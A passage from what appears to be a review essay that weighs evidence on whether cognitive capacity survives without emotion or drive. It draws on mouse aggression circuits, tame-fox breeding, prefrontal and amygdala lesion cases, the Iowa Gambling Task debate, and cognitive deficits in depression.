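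*Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* applied a different model to the recordings from one mouse and also found something close to a line attractor. Similar patterns occur during mating. Nair and colleagues found one in males, mostly involving different VMHvl cells from those involved in aggression, and Liu, Nair and colleagues (2024) found one in females in *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*. The VMHvl may sustain several motives in the same way.

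A model fitted to recordings can't show whether VMHvl cells sustain the state themselves or pass on a slow signal from somewhere else. *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (Vinograd, Nair and colleagues, 2024) tested this by stimulating chosen cells. The method required holding the mouse's head still under a microscope, so the mouse watched other mice fighting instead of fighting itself. In freely moving mice, watching and fighting had produced the slow pattern in largely the same cells, with an overlap of about 70%.

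After removing the other mice, the researchers used two-second pulses of light, 20 seconds apart, to stimulate five of the cells that contributed most to the slow pattern. The first three pulses pushed the activity of the whole group progressively higher, because the effect of each had not worn off before the next. When they stimulated five cells from a faster pattern, the activity jumped and fell back. The slow cells also tended to excite each other, and the state lasted longer in mice whose slow cells had stronger links to one another (*r*² = 0.87, in eight mice).

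This is good evidence that cells in the VMHvl can hold the state without continuing input from a fight. It doesn't show that raising the state makes a mouse more aggressive, because the stimulation caused no obvious change in behaviour and the mice could not have attacked anyway. Lin's experiment shows that stimulating the region causes attack, but it did not target the slow cells specifically. We also don't know whether the state feels like anything. Vinograd and colleagues call it "affective", but LeDoux could accept every result and call the state the activity of a survival circuit.

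Later work suggests that lasting aggressive states occur in more than one part of the brain. *Cell type-specific contributions to a persistent aggressive internal state in female Drosophila* (2025) reports that stimulating one type of cell in female fruit flies left them in an aggressive state for minutes, while stimulating another type caused aggression only during the stimulation. The first type did not stay active, so other cells must have maintained the state. *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression* (2025) describes sustained activity in the mouse's medial preoptic area during attacks on pups. Nair and colleagues had found no line attractor in that area when adult males fought. A treatment that silenced the VMHvl might therefore leave some kinds of aggression unaffected.

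The results may also differ between the sexes. De Moura Oliveira, Bodea and Bakker (2025) destroyed a small cluster of VMHvl cells in male and female mice and concluded that the cluster's role in social behaviour depends on sex (*Ventromedial hypothalamus (VMHvl) nNOS neurons regulate social behaviors in a sex-specific manner*). Nair and colleagues describe another group of VMHvl cells that mothers need in order to attack intruders. Stimulating these cells can make a peaceful virgin female attack. Silencing them would prevent some unprovoked violence, but it would also stop a mother from defending her young.

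### Breeding foxes for tameness

Lin's mice grew up with a working attack circuit and lost the use of it for a few days as adults. Selective breeding can alter an animal's temperament from birth, so it could help show whether intelligence develops normally with less fear and aggression.

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Siberia. According to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, he started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. The breeders selected only foxes that were friendly towards a human experimenter, for example those that whined and wagged their tails. In each generation, they bred from about 5% of the males and 20% of the females. They sometimes brought in foxes from other farms to limit inbreeding.

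Most of the original foxes reacted to people with fear, aggression or both. *Human Social Evolution* reports that several generations later, the selected foxes eagerly sought human contact. *Being a Dog* adds that they had much less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood. The institute also bred a second line for aggression (Dugatkin, 2018) and kept unselected foxes for comparison. Nobody selected foxes for learning ability, so any change in it would be a by-product.

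In 2005 the anthropologist Brian Hare and his colleagues published a test of one such by-product, the ability to understand human gestures. Scientific American's *Did Dogs Gain Their Social Intelligence By Accident?* describes four experiments. In the first, an experimenter hid food in one of two bowls, then looked at and pointed to the one with the food. Eleven tame fox kits did as well as 11 dog puppies, and both groups did much better than chance. When the experimenter gave no hint, the kits could not reliably find the food, so they had not simply been smelling it.

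Another experiment compared tame kits with unselected ones on the same task. Both groups did better than chance, but the tame kits followed the gesture more often.

The other two experiments used toys. In the first, the experimenter touched one of two toys in front of a kit's pen and then moved both within reach. The 17 tame kits tended to choose the touched toy, but the 17 unselected kits did not. In the second, an object rather than a person appeared to move the toy, and the two groups no longer differed significantly. The unselected kits chose the moved toy more often when an object had moved it than when a person had.

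The unselected kits could already follow a pointing hand to some extent, and they did about as well as the tame kits when no person moved the toy. They were probably too wary of people, or too uninterested in them, to make full use of an ability they already had. This explanation is simpler than the idea that breeding against fear and aggression made the foxes more intelligent, and it fits the results better. It is essentially Hare's own hypothesis, that reduced fear let the foxes use existing problem-solving skills with humans. The tame kits' higher scores may therefore reflect motivation as well as ability, as may the low scores of Kraepelin's patients on the letter test.

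Other animals can learn to use human signals without a history of domestication. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* cites dolphins and seals that seem to understand what people are communicating, usually after years of close contact with humans.

### Did the foxes' intelligence change?

Following a pointing finger is only one social skill. To find out whether general learning changed, researchers would have to test the tame, aggressive and unselected foxes on a range of tasks that do not depend on comfort with people. The available studies have done only part of this.

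Mukhamedshina compared all three groups of foxes in *Does the selection of fox for their reactions to humans*. The tame foxes were less afraid of new objects. They also tried a greater variety of actions in a test of how they behaved as their focus on a food reward weakened. Trying more things can help an animal find a solution, but it can also be a sign of restlessness.

Besogonova, Mukhamedshina and Kostitsyna (2026), in *Some aspects of solving complex tasks by domesticated silver foxes*, warn that tame foxes are excitable enough to distort tests of their cognition. They cite earlier work in which tame foxes explored more successfully but concentrated less, even on things that mattered to them. Breeding seems to have replaced fear of people with excitement about them, so a tame fox is a poor model of a mind without emotion.

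Besogonova and colleagues gave 16 tame pups five sessions with toys and structures to climb, and compared them with 16 untrained tame pups. In the final test, the trained pups were faster to crawl under a structure, but about half of the measures showed no reliable difference. The untrained pups seemed more agitated, and the researchers think this often kept them from finishing the tasks. However, the differences in two measured signs of agitation, urination and displaced activity such as scratching the floor, were small enough to be due to chance. Every pup came from the tame line, so the study cannot show how selection affected intelligence.

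Wider reviews disagree about how domestication affects cognition. Besogonova and colleagues cite studies in which animals raised in human surroundings generally had lower cognitive abilities than wild ones. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* concludes that domesticated animals' abilities have changed only marginally, and that changes in their behaviour are usually changes in how easily it is triggered. In one experiment it cites, researchers bred junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, for less fear of humans. The birds became calmer and more tolerant of each other, but also explored less. Reducing fear left some other motives intact, since the birds were still as keen to perch and bathe in dust, but birds that explore less may also have fewer chances to learn.

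Genetic evidence is compatible with a real change in the foxes' learning ability. Dugatkin notes that a gene in a region linked to their domestication affects how connections between brain cells change, which is important for memory. But two groups can differ in such a gene and still learn equally well, and the gene may also affect temperament.

### The foxes' earlier history

In 2019 the biologist Kathryn Lord and her colleagues objected that Belyaev had not started with wild foxes. Many of his founding foxes' ancestors came from fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada. *Fear and Foxes* says that the Canadian foxes had beautiful fur and could reproduce in captivity, and *Being a Dog* reports that breeders had already selected them for docility for more than 50 generations. If so, some of the changes credited to Belyaev may have begun long before 1959.

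The objection is mainly about the "domestication syndrome", the idea that tameness brings floppy ears, curly tails and other physical changes. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (2023) also disputes that idea. This dispute matters because Wrangham uses anatomy as evidence that humans domesticated themselves. Lyudmila Trut, who had worked on the fox experiment from its early years, and two colleagues rejected the comparison with the Canadian foxes in a 2020 reply.

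Lord's objection is less of a problem for the findings about behaviour. Most of the founders were still afraid of people or aggressive towards them, whatever their ancestors' history, and their selected descendants were not. The unselected foxes also came from farm stock, so a history of captivity cannot easily explain why tame kits followed gestures more often. Chance is a more serious worry, because Hare's kits came from a single tame line and two populations bred separately can come to differ by chance. Researchers at the same institute have since bred tame and aggressive mink and rats, as *A Principal Components Analysis and Functional Annotation of Differentially Expressed Genes* describes. If tame animals of those species also followed human gestures better than unselected ones, chance would be a less likely explanation.

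### From mice and foxes to people

In Caltech's announcement of the 2011 mouse study, David Anderson, who worked on it, said that for 500 years the only viable treatments for pathological violence had been execution or imprisonment. He called the study an important step towards understanding violence. All vertebrates have a hypothalamus, and surgeons have operated on the human one to reduce aggression, so this research could plausibly lead to a treatment for people.

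But a male mouse that attacks an intruder has much simpler reasons than a man who plans to ruin his former business partner. The hypothalamus might supply some of the man's drive, but we can't learn from mice how much of his motive would remain without that contribution.

Nair and colleagues mention work in which VMHvl cells contributed to an animal's motivation to seek a fight, as measured by learned responses. Of these experiments, this work comes closest to studying planned aggression, and it suggests that the region can influence an aggressive goal before the attack begins. But it still concerns an animal that wants to fight. A mugger may want only the victim's money, so silencing the equivalent cells in his brain might not change his plans.

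## People who lost emotion or drive through brain damage

Tumours, strokes and accidents sometimes damage the parts of the brain that emotion or motivation depends on. This damage is much less precise than silencing one small group of cells in a mouse. But people can take an intelligence test and describe what they feel, and their relatives and employers can say what they were like before.

### EVR's test scores and his life

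In 1985 Paul Eslinger and the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient they called EVR, also known as Elliot. He was a successful accountant. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* describes him as a happily married father of two and a leader in his community. When he was 35, doctors found a large tumour pressing on both his frontal lobes. Surgeons removed it, but he was left with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, which helps link choices to their emotional value.

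*Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (Loring and Meador, 2006) reports that EVR went back to work after three months but soon quit to go into a building partnership with a former colleague whom their employer had fired. He lost all his savings. Several employers then dismissed him, mostly for lateness and disorganisation. His wife left him, and he remarried and divorced again. He spent some days entirely on shaving and washing his hair, and he refused to part with dead houseplants, six broken fans and five broken television sets. According to *Economic and social values in the brain*, he could take hours to decide where to eat, discussing each restaurant's seating plan and menu.

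Two years after the operation, he scored 120 for verbal IQ, 108 for performance IQ (visual and practical puzzles) and 140 for memory, on scales where the average is 100. He also did well on a card-sorting test that requires working out an unstated rule and noticing when it changes. One assessor decided that nothing was wrong with his brain and that he needed psychotherapy.

EVR could also answer questions about how other people should behave. An examiner told him about a psychiatrist who refused to treat a patient after learning that the patient had resorted to cannibalism to stay alive. EVR replied that a psychiatrist's duty was to treat the man's illness, not to judge what he had done. Loring and Meador think the most valuable part of the case is the contrast between EVR's sound judgement about stories and his poor judgement in his own life.

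By the usual measures, EVR's cognitive capacity survived. But in an IQ test the examiner chooses the problem, explains the goal and says when to stop, while in ordinary life people have to do all of this themselves. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) describes tasks with less structure. Patients with this kind of damage were inefficient and broke rules when they had to complete a list of errands in a shopping centre. They also had trouble making a workable plan to save money, and when they searched for an apartment they found fewer feasible options than healthy people, despite taking longer. If cognitive capacity includes solving problems like these, the damage had reduced it in a way the usual tests did not detect.

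Doctors had made a similar mistake with Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron bar through the front of his brain. Henry Bigelow, a sceptical doctor from Harvard, examined him and declared him "quite recovered in faculties of body and mind". For about twenty years, medical writers cited Gage as proof that a person could lose much of the brain without any mental change. In 1868 Gage's doctor, John Harlow, reported that Gage's employers had refused to take him back because he had become fitful, profane and unable to stick to a plan.

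Another patient, K.M., fractured his skull at 16, developed severe epilepsy and became violent and destructive. When he was 27, the surgeon Wilder Penfield treated the epilepsy by removing about a third of both frontal lobes. K.M. became pleasant and considerate, and later served in the army. His IQ rose from 83 to 94, although practice and a different version of the test may explain the gain. The removed tissue had apparently been disturbing the rest of his brain, so we can't assume that his behaviour changed because he lost something the tissue normally did. His violence ended with no measurable loss of intelligence, which gives some support to the claim that the two can be separated. But the violence had started with a brain injury, so his case is weak evidence about ordinary anger.

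### Which emotions the damage removed

Some people with damage like EVR's are calm and unfeeling, but Schneider and Koenigs list irritability and poor tolerance of frustration among its usual effects, alongside blunted emotion. *Impaired social response reversal* (2000) notes that aggression often increases.

A study of Vietnam veterans with head wounds shows that the loss of emotion can be selective. Veterans with ventromedial damage had lower rates of depression than other veterans. They reported as much fatigue and lost sleep, but far less sadness, guilt and worthlessness.

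Games with money suggest that anger can survive brain damage that reduces guilt and generosity. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing, so someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. Patients with ventromedial damage rejected unfair offers more often than other people, although the difference shrank when the experimenters made the money more immediate. In other games, the patients gave less to anonymous partners and repaid less of what those partners had entrusted to them. If this pattern is typical, the damage removes some of the emotions that keep people from harming others but leaves resentment in place. EVR does not fit this pattern completely, because his temper and manners remained appropriate.

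Researchers also disagree about what these patients feel. One study found that they felt less regret than normal after losing a gamble, but a later one found normal regret. Schneider and Koenigs suggest that the patients in the first study had damage extending further to the side of the frontal lobe. A third study found that patients responded normally when experimenters tried to change their mood, but had more negative feelings than usual in everyday life.

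Such disagreements are hard to settle because the patient groups are small. Schneider and Koenigs map the brain damage in eight studies, each of which had between five and ten ventromedial patients. The patients' injuries also differ. A tumour grows slowly and gives the brain time to compensate, whereas a blow to the head can tear connections far from the visible wound. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex also has no agreed borders, so two patients with the same diagnosis may have lost different tissue.

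### The somatic marker hypothesis and the Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio explains patients like EVR with the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means "of the body"). Suppose a woman lends money to a charming acquaintance, and her stomach tightens and her heart pounds when she learns she won't be repaid. According to the hypothesis, her ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and that bodily state.

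A year later another charming man asks her for a loan. The stored link brings back some of the earlier state, and the thought of saying yes feels bad. This feeling, the somatic marker, puts her off before she has finished working out the risks. A pleasant marker could draw her towards a good option. *Unconscious knowledge* explains that the brain can also reproduce the state internally, without the body, through what Damasio calls the "as-if body loop".

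Someone without markers could list the arguments for and against each restaurant, but no restaurant would feel better or worse than another. On this account, EVR's reasoning was intact, but he lacked the signals that normally help people decide.

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and others designed the Iowa Gambling Task to test such decisions in the laboratory. The player gets $2,000 in play money and picks cards one at a time from four decks, trying to win as much as possible. Every card wins money, but some also carry a penalty. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists the payments.

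| | Deck A | Deck B | Deck C | Deck D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win on each card | $100 | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| Penalties in ten cards | five, from $150 to $350 | one of $1,250 | five of $50 | one of $250 |
| Result after ten cards | −$250 | −$250 | +$250 | +$250 |

The player therefore loses an average of $25 a card from decks A and B, and gains an average of $25 a card from C and D. The player doesn't know this, or that the game ends after 100 cards.

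*The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) summarises a 1997 experiment in which researchers measured players' skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly, and stopped the game at intervals to ask what they knew. Healthy players began to prefer the good decks, and to sweat before choosing from a bad one, when they could not yet say which decks were good. On average, they had a hunch by about the 50th card and understood the game by about the 80th.

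Patients with ventromedial damage sweated when they won or lost, but not when they were about to take a card from a bad deck. They kept choosing the bad decks, A and B, and several did so even after working out that these decks were bad.

These patients might have found large wins irresistible, not minded losses, or ignored the future. According to *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia*, Bechara's group tried to distinguish between these explanations with a version of the task in which the punishment came immediately and the reward came later. The patients again preferred the bad decks. A weakness for immediate rewards could not explain this, and the group concluded that the patients were insensitive to the future.

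### What the players knew

In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) suspected that the healthy players had known more than they said. The original questions were vague, such as "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game," so a player with only a tentative idea might not have mentioned it.

Twenty students played with the original questions, and another 20 with a detailed questionnaire that asked them to rate each deck, estimate its wins and losses, and choose one deck to play for the rest of the game. When first questioned, after 20 cards, most of the students given the questionnaire could already identify a deck that had paid well so far. Their answers showed this knowledge more reliably than their play did. In a later reanalysis, Maia and McClelland (2005) found that at least 80% knew by the 50th card that the $50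 decks were the good ones.

If so, the sweating might result from what players already know instead of guiding them before they know it. It might also be a response to uncertainty rather than a warning. Maia and McClelland cite an experiment by Tomb and colleagues, who changed the game so that the payments from the good decks varied most. Players then sweated more before choosing a good deck.

Maia and McClelland also suggested that the patients may have played poorly because they had trouble dropping a choice that used to pay. The bad decks look best at first. Deck B pays $100 per card, and its $1,250 penalty first comes around the ninth or tenth card, so a player with this trouble would keep choosing it. Fellows and Farah tested this explanation by reordering the cards so that the bad decks no longer had an early advantage. Patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as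 healthy people. This is a serious problem for the original explanation, because patients without somatic markers should have done badly whatever the order of the cards.

Bechara and colleagues replied that, under the hypothesis, knowledge without an emotional signal may not lead to a good decision. They said it never required players to be unaware of which decks were bad, or markers to be unconscious, and they pointed to the patients who knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway. Like healthy players, the patients left a bad deck after a loss, but they came back to it sooner and more often. Bechara and colleagues added that dropping a choice that was once rewarded requires a "stop" signal, which they think is emotional.

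Maia and McClelland answered that the stop signal need not involve the body. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex connects directly to the striatum, a deeper structure that helps select actions, and the signal could take that shorter route. They accept that their results do not disprove the somatic marker hypothesis, but they argue that all of the evidence can be explained without it.

Neither side had yet compared detailed knowledge with bodily responses in the same players. In *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge but not differential somatic activity*, Fernie and Tunney (2013) measured players' skin conductance and, after every ten cards, asked what they knew about the game. They concluded that learning followed knowledge, not a difference in skin conductance between good and bad choices. This supports Maia and McClelland's view for healthy players.

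Dunn and others point out in a critical review that the evidence for the hypothesis comes largely from this one game. Bechara and colleagues reply that their main evidence has always been patients with intact intelligence, impaired emotion and disastrous lives. But that combination has more than one explanation. According to Maia and McClelland, the damage typically spans a region that anatomists can divide into nearly a dozen areas. Damage to one area might blunt emotion and damage to its neighbour might impair decisions, with neither effect causing the other.

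EVR's case is therefore weaker evidence that reasoning needs emotion than it first appears, but it is still good evidence that a high IQ does not guarantee sensible choices. Emotion can also make decisions worse. Bechara and colleagues acknowledge that patients with ventromedial damage make better decisions than healthy people on certain tasks. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making following ventromedial prefrontal cortex damage* found a similar advantage in 17 patients compared with 33 healthy adults.

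### SM's missing fear

The patient known as SM has Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic disorder that damaged the amygdala on both sides of her brain. Science News' *Nothing to fear but suffocation* describes her laughing at horror films, grabbing dangerous snakes and staying calm when men threaten her with knives. Her general intelligence is broadly normal. The Scientist's *Scaring Those Who Have No Fear* reported that SM, then 44, had not described feeling any fear since childhood.

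Brain damage can change how a person sees the social world without removing her knowledge of it. *Impaired spontaneous anthropomorphizing despite intact perception and social knowledge* (Heberlein and Adolphs, 2004) describes a patient with amygdala damage on both sides who watched a film of moving shapes. Most people describe such films as a story in which, for example, one triangle bullies another. This patient described only the geometry, although her perception and social knowledge were intact.

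SM's case seemed to show that a person could lose fear completely and still think normally. Justin Feinstein and his colleagues then had her take one deep breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which feels like suffocation but is not dangerous in that amount. They did not expect her to react, because in mice the amygdala itself detects carbon dioxide and triggers fear.

She panicked, and so did twin sisters with the same disease. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013) describes how the women gasped, their hearts raced and they tried to rip off their masks. Afterwards, they called the sensation panic and said it was completely new to them. *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage* (Feinstein, 2013) concludes that people can feel fear without an amygdala, and distinguishes external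 threats from danger signals that arise inside the body.

SM had apparently lost one important trigger for fear but kept the ability to feel it. This fits LeDoux's distinction between detecting a threat and feeling afraid. It also makes it less certain that other patients have lost an emotion, because researchers may not have found the right trigger. Patients with ventromedial damage, for example, react to losing money but not to the prospect of losing it. Bechara and Damasio proposed that the ventromedial cortex produces emotion in response to thoughts and memories, and that events themselves can set off emotion without it.

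SM comes closer than EVR to showing that intelligence can develop without a particular emotion, because most of her fear had gone by the end of childhood. But the fear she lost was of outside threats, and she can evidently still find a horror film funny. Her case doesn't show how a child who was never curious, pleased or annoyed would learn.

### Patients who start almost nothing

Unlike EVR, who had many plans, most of them bad, some patients have almost none. Their damage is usually in the basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep in the brain that help to select and start actions. The French neurologist Dominique Laplane called the condition "loss of psychic self-activation", as *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* explains. Other researchers call it auto-activation deficit or athymhormia.

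*Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* describes the main signs. Patients hardly move or speak unless someone prompts them. They take almost no initiative, lose interest in things they used to enjoy and seem emotionally flat. They also report that their minds are empty, so thoughts as well as actions seem to no longer start by themselves. According to *The Possible Role of Apathy on Conflict Monitoring*, many stay in the same place or position all day.

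Prompting temporarily reverses the condition. A retired bookkeeper with it might sit in an armchair from breakfast until his daughter asks him to check the gas bill. He reads it, notices that the company has charged for the same month twice and works out the refund. Then he puts the bill down and sits there until she speaks to him again. He can still do the arithmetic, but he would never have checked the bill without being asked.

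Of all the brain-damaged patients, people like this come closest to having cognitive capacity without motivation. Some have no measurable cognitive deficit, but many others have trouble planning and switching between tasks, so their loss is often less confined to motivation than the bookkeeper's was. *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome Following Bilateral Thalamic and Right Putaminal Stroke* (De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues, 2008) describes a patient who lost initiative after a stroke but also planned poorly and confabulated (produced false memories without intending to deceive).

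It is less clear how much emotion these patients lose. *The Possible Role of Apathy on Conflict Monitoring* describes their emotional reactions as weak and brief. But *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* presents a theory by Levy and Dubois in which emotion could be largely intact. In a healthy person, the basal ganglia amplify signals that help the frontal lobes select a thought or an action. After the damage, the patient can still respond emotionally to a situation, but the prospect of a reward no longer prompts them to act to get it. If that is right, the bookkeeper might be glad to get a refund but never ask for one.

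People with a related problem called adynamia often know what they want and talk about their plans, but lack the drive to begin. This suggests that the ability to have a goal and the ability to put effort into it can fail separately.

When the bookkeeper's daughter asks him about the bill, her request may give him a motive for a few minutes, such as a wish to please her. We can therefore conclude that he can reason without generating his own motives, but not that he can reason without any motive. He also learned arithmetic long before his brain damage, when he had the drive to practise it. Follow-up studies have found that patients' initiative does not recover significantly, and that some patients clearly deteriorate. They could be losing skills through disuse, as Kraepelin thought his own patients did, although the brain disease itself might also cause the decline.

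A man in this condition is unlikely to spend three weeks planning revenge, and just as unlikely to visit a friend in hospital unless somebody takes him. Losing this much drive would prevent most planned harm, but it would also end most of what he used to do for other people.

### Damage that makes people more harmful

Steven Anderson and his colleagues reported in 1999 on two young adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before the age of 16 months. The first, a woman of 20, had been run over by a car at 15 months. She seemed to recover within days, but by the age of three she did not respond normally to punishment. As a teenager, she stole from her family and from shops and was verbally and physically abusive. She had a baby at 18 and showed no sensitivity to its needs.

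Surgeons had removed a tumour from the second patient's right frontal lobe when he was three months old. At 23 he could not keep a job, often lied for no obvious reason, committed petty thefts and sometimes assaulted people. He did nothing to support his child.

*The role of medial prefrontal cortex in early social cognition* reports that both had typical basic cognitive abilities but approached moral dilemmas mainly from their own point of view. Unlike EVR, they could not say what a decent person would do, presumably because they had never learned it. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* cites two further studies in which earlier brain damage led to milder cognitive problems and more severe moral ones.

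These cases suggest that intelligence can develop normally in someone whose emotions are abnormal from infancy. Both patients developed ordinary intelligence despite early damage to a region important for emotion. But neither grew up without emotion. They seem to have lacked a normal response to punishment and had little concern for other people, and they were certainly capable of hostility. So they had kept an anti-social part of human motivation and lost some of what normally restrains it.

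Two patients are a very small sample, and their injuries differed, since the woman had damage on both sides of the brain and the man on only one. A car accident can also cause damage that a scan does not show. A few similar cases support the finding. Schneider and Koenigs describe J.P., whose frontal lobes were abnormal from birth. He had average intelligence, and as he grew up he lied constantly, stole cars and got into fights. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft and colleagues, 2011) reports neurological and psychiatric problems in a 14-year-old boy born with a malformation confined to the left ventromedial cortex.

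Damage to the same region in adulthood changes how people judge harm. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and his colleagues gave patients a set of moral dilemmas. In a standard example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen, and the only way to stop it is to push a stranger off a footbridge into its path. Most people find this hard to accept, but patients with ventromedial damage were more willing to approve of such acts. Philosophers call this the utilitarian answer because it minimises deaths. In a later study, patients also sweated less than other people while endorsing this kind of harm. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* suggests that these patients probably find the thought of personally hurting someone less unpleasant.

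Damage to the hippocampus, a structure essential for memory, can have the opposite effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016), patients with this damage were more likely than healthy people to reject harming one person to save several, and the dilemmas aroused them more. Together, the two results suggest that the strength of a person's emotional reaction affects their moral judgment, although the hippocampal patients' memory problems may also have affected how they understood the dilemmas.

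Approving of the push does not show an anti-social motive, because the aim is to save five lives, and some philosophers would give the same answer after careful thought. Other findings are more worrying. Patients with ventromedial damage judged failed attempts to hurt someone less harshly than other people did. Patients whose damage dated from early childhood even endorsed violent acts that were plainly selfish.

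Behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia, which gradually destroys parts of the frontal lobes, produces some of the same changes in later life. Patients tend to lose empathy and become emotionally shallow, and they too give more utilitarian answers. They are poor evidence about whether intelligence can survive without emotion, because the disease spreads and eventually damages thinking as well. But they show that a person can lose social emotions after a lifetime of having them.

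Doctors cannot yet predict which patients with brain damage will commit crimes. *Neurobiological Correlates in Forensic Assessment* reports that offenders have had more head injuries than the general population, and that people with prefrontal damage are more often aggressive. But violent and reckless people also get into more fights and accidents, so in some cases the temperament may have come before the injury. Other people with the same kind of damage never offend.

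## Thinking and feeling in depression and bipolar disorder

Injuries like EVR's are rare, but depression is common, and it changes what people feel and want without destroying any visible part of the brain. Many depressed people have anhedonia, which means they get less pleasure from things they used to enjoy or lose interest in them. A keen gardener may let her tomatoes die because she no longer cares whether they grow. If thinking depends on that kind of interest, her thinking should also get worse.

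But depression does not remove all emotion. The same woman may feel guilty about the tomatoes and dread every phone call, so her case is mainly evidence about the loss of pleasure and drive.

### Average scores during a depressive episode

During an episode, depressed people do somewhat worse than healthy people on most kinds of cognitive test. *Cognitive impairment in depression* (Rock, Roiser and colleagues, 2014) pooled studies that used the same computerised battery of tests and found average deficits of 0.34 to 0.65 SD in memory, attention and executive function (planning and controlling one's own thinking). By the formula given earlier, between 26% and 37% of depressed people would still score above the healthy average. *Assessment of cognitive domains in major depressive disorders* (2025), a newer meta-analysis of the same battery, found that results varied with patients' age, IQ,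 and the severity and length of their illness.

Slow thinking is the most consistent cognitive problem in depression. *Neurocognitive deficits in depression* reviews research published between 2009 and 2019, and 12 of the 15 studies that measured processing speed found that patients were significantly slower. Most used a test in which people join numbered circles in order as fast as they can.

*Cognitive functioning in the first-episode of major depressive disorder* (2017) found the deficits in people who had never been depressed before, so they do not take years of illness to appear. Antidepressants do not explain them either. In *Hot and cold cognitive disturbances in antidepressant-free patients with major depressive disorder*, Dam, Stenbæk and colleagues (2021) tested 92 Danish patients who had taken no antidepressants for at least two months. Compared with 103 healthy people, the patients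 remembered fewer words from a list, did worse at sorting mixed letters and numbers in their heads, and took about 31 milliseconds longer to react to a signal. All the participants had IQs in the normal range. Dam and colleagues suspect that their healthy volunteers were unusually high-functioning, which would make the patients look worse.

### How many patients are clearly impaired

A moderate average deficit could mean that almost every patient thinks slightly less well, or that a minority think much less well. Suppose 27% of patients score 1.5 SDs below the healthy average and the other 73% score at that average. The average deficit is then about 0.4 SD, well within the range that Rock and colleagues found, although most patients have no deficit.

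In *A Cognitive Biotype of Depression and Symptoms, Behavior Measures, Neural Circuits*, Hack, Tozzi and colleagues (2023) statistically sorted 1,008 depressed adults into two groups by their scores in nine areas of cognition. One group, 27% of the patients, was markedly impaired in all nine. The other scored well within the healthy range. The two groups differed by less than one point on a standard clinical scale of depression, so the patients with intact cognition were not simply the ones with mild depression.

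This is some of the best evidence that ordinary thinking can survive a severe disturbance of mood. *Parsing the heterogeneity of depression* found a similar split among 163 Chinese patients. But the sorting method divides people into groups even when their scores vary continuously, so the exact percentage means little. Dam and colleagues cite estimates of clear impairment from 21% to 44%, depending on the tests and the cutoff. If the cutoff were one standard deviation below the healthy average, 16% of healthy people would also count as impaired.

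Some of the impaired patients may have had low scores before they became depressed. In *Dealing with heterogeneity of cognitive dysfunction in acute depression*, the most impaired group had on average two years less schooling than the group with preserved cognition, and an IQ almost one SD lower. Depression might have lowered their IQ scores, but it is less likely to explain their shorter schooling, unless it began in adolescence.

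### Hot and cold tests

Dam and colleagues also gave their patients several of the hot tasks in the EMOTICOM battery. The patients were more likely than healthy people to mistake other expressions for sadness. When a sad face gradually became neutral, they kept seeing sadness in it for longer.

In another task, people looked at cartoons of someone doing harm or suffering it, and rated how they would feel as one of the characters. Depressed patients rated their guilt and shame about half a point higher than other people did on a seven-point scale. The difference seemed largest when they imagined being the victim of deliberate harm. On the bargaining theory, deliberate harm should make a victim angry. Dam and colleagues think depressed people tend to blame themselves where others would blame the offender. But the main outcomes were guilt and shame, so the study does not show whether the patients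 were also less angry.

The researchers then sorted the patients by their results on both kinds of task.

| Patients | Hot tasks | Cold tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | strong bias towards negative emotion | normal, except for slow reactions |
| 28 | bias towards positive emotion | moderate deficits |
| 26 | large disturbances, with extreme guilt and shame | large deficits |

The first two rows are only tentative evidence for a double dissociation, in which some patients had distorted emotional judgement with nearly normal memory and others had the reverse. The analysis was exploratory, and the groups differ on these tasks partly because the researchers used the same tasks to form them. Hack and colleagues' results also complicate the third row, because their cognitively impaired patients blamed themselves less than the others did.

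Performance on individual tasks, hot or cold, had almost no relation to how depressed the patients were. If low mood directly interfered with thinking, the most depressed patients should have had the worst scores. But the study included only people with moderate to severe depression, and a correlation is hard to detect when everyone is ill to a similar degree.

*Toward an Understanding of Decision Making in Severe Mental Illness* argues that research has refuted the opposition between hot emotion and cold cognition, because emotion is part of how people make decisions. The two are also hard to separate in practice. Dam and colleagues used a word list as a cold test of memory, but it included pleasant and unpleasant words. Even a test with only neutral material requires people to care enough to try.

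### After the depression lifts

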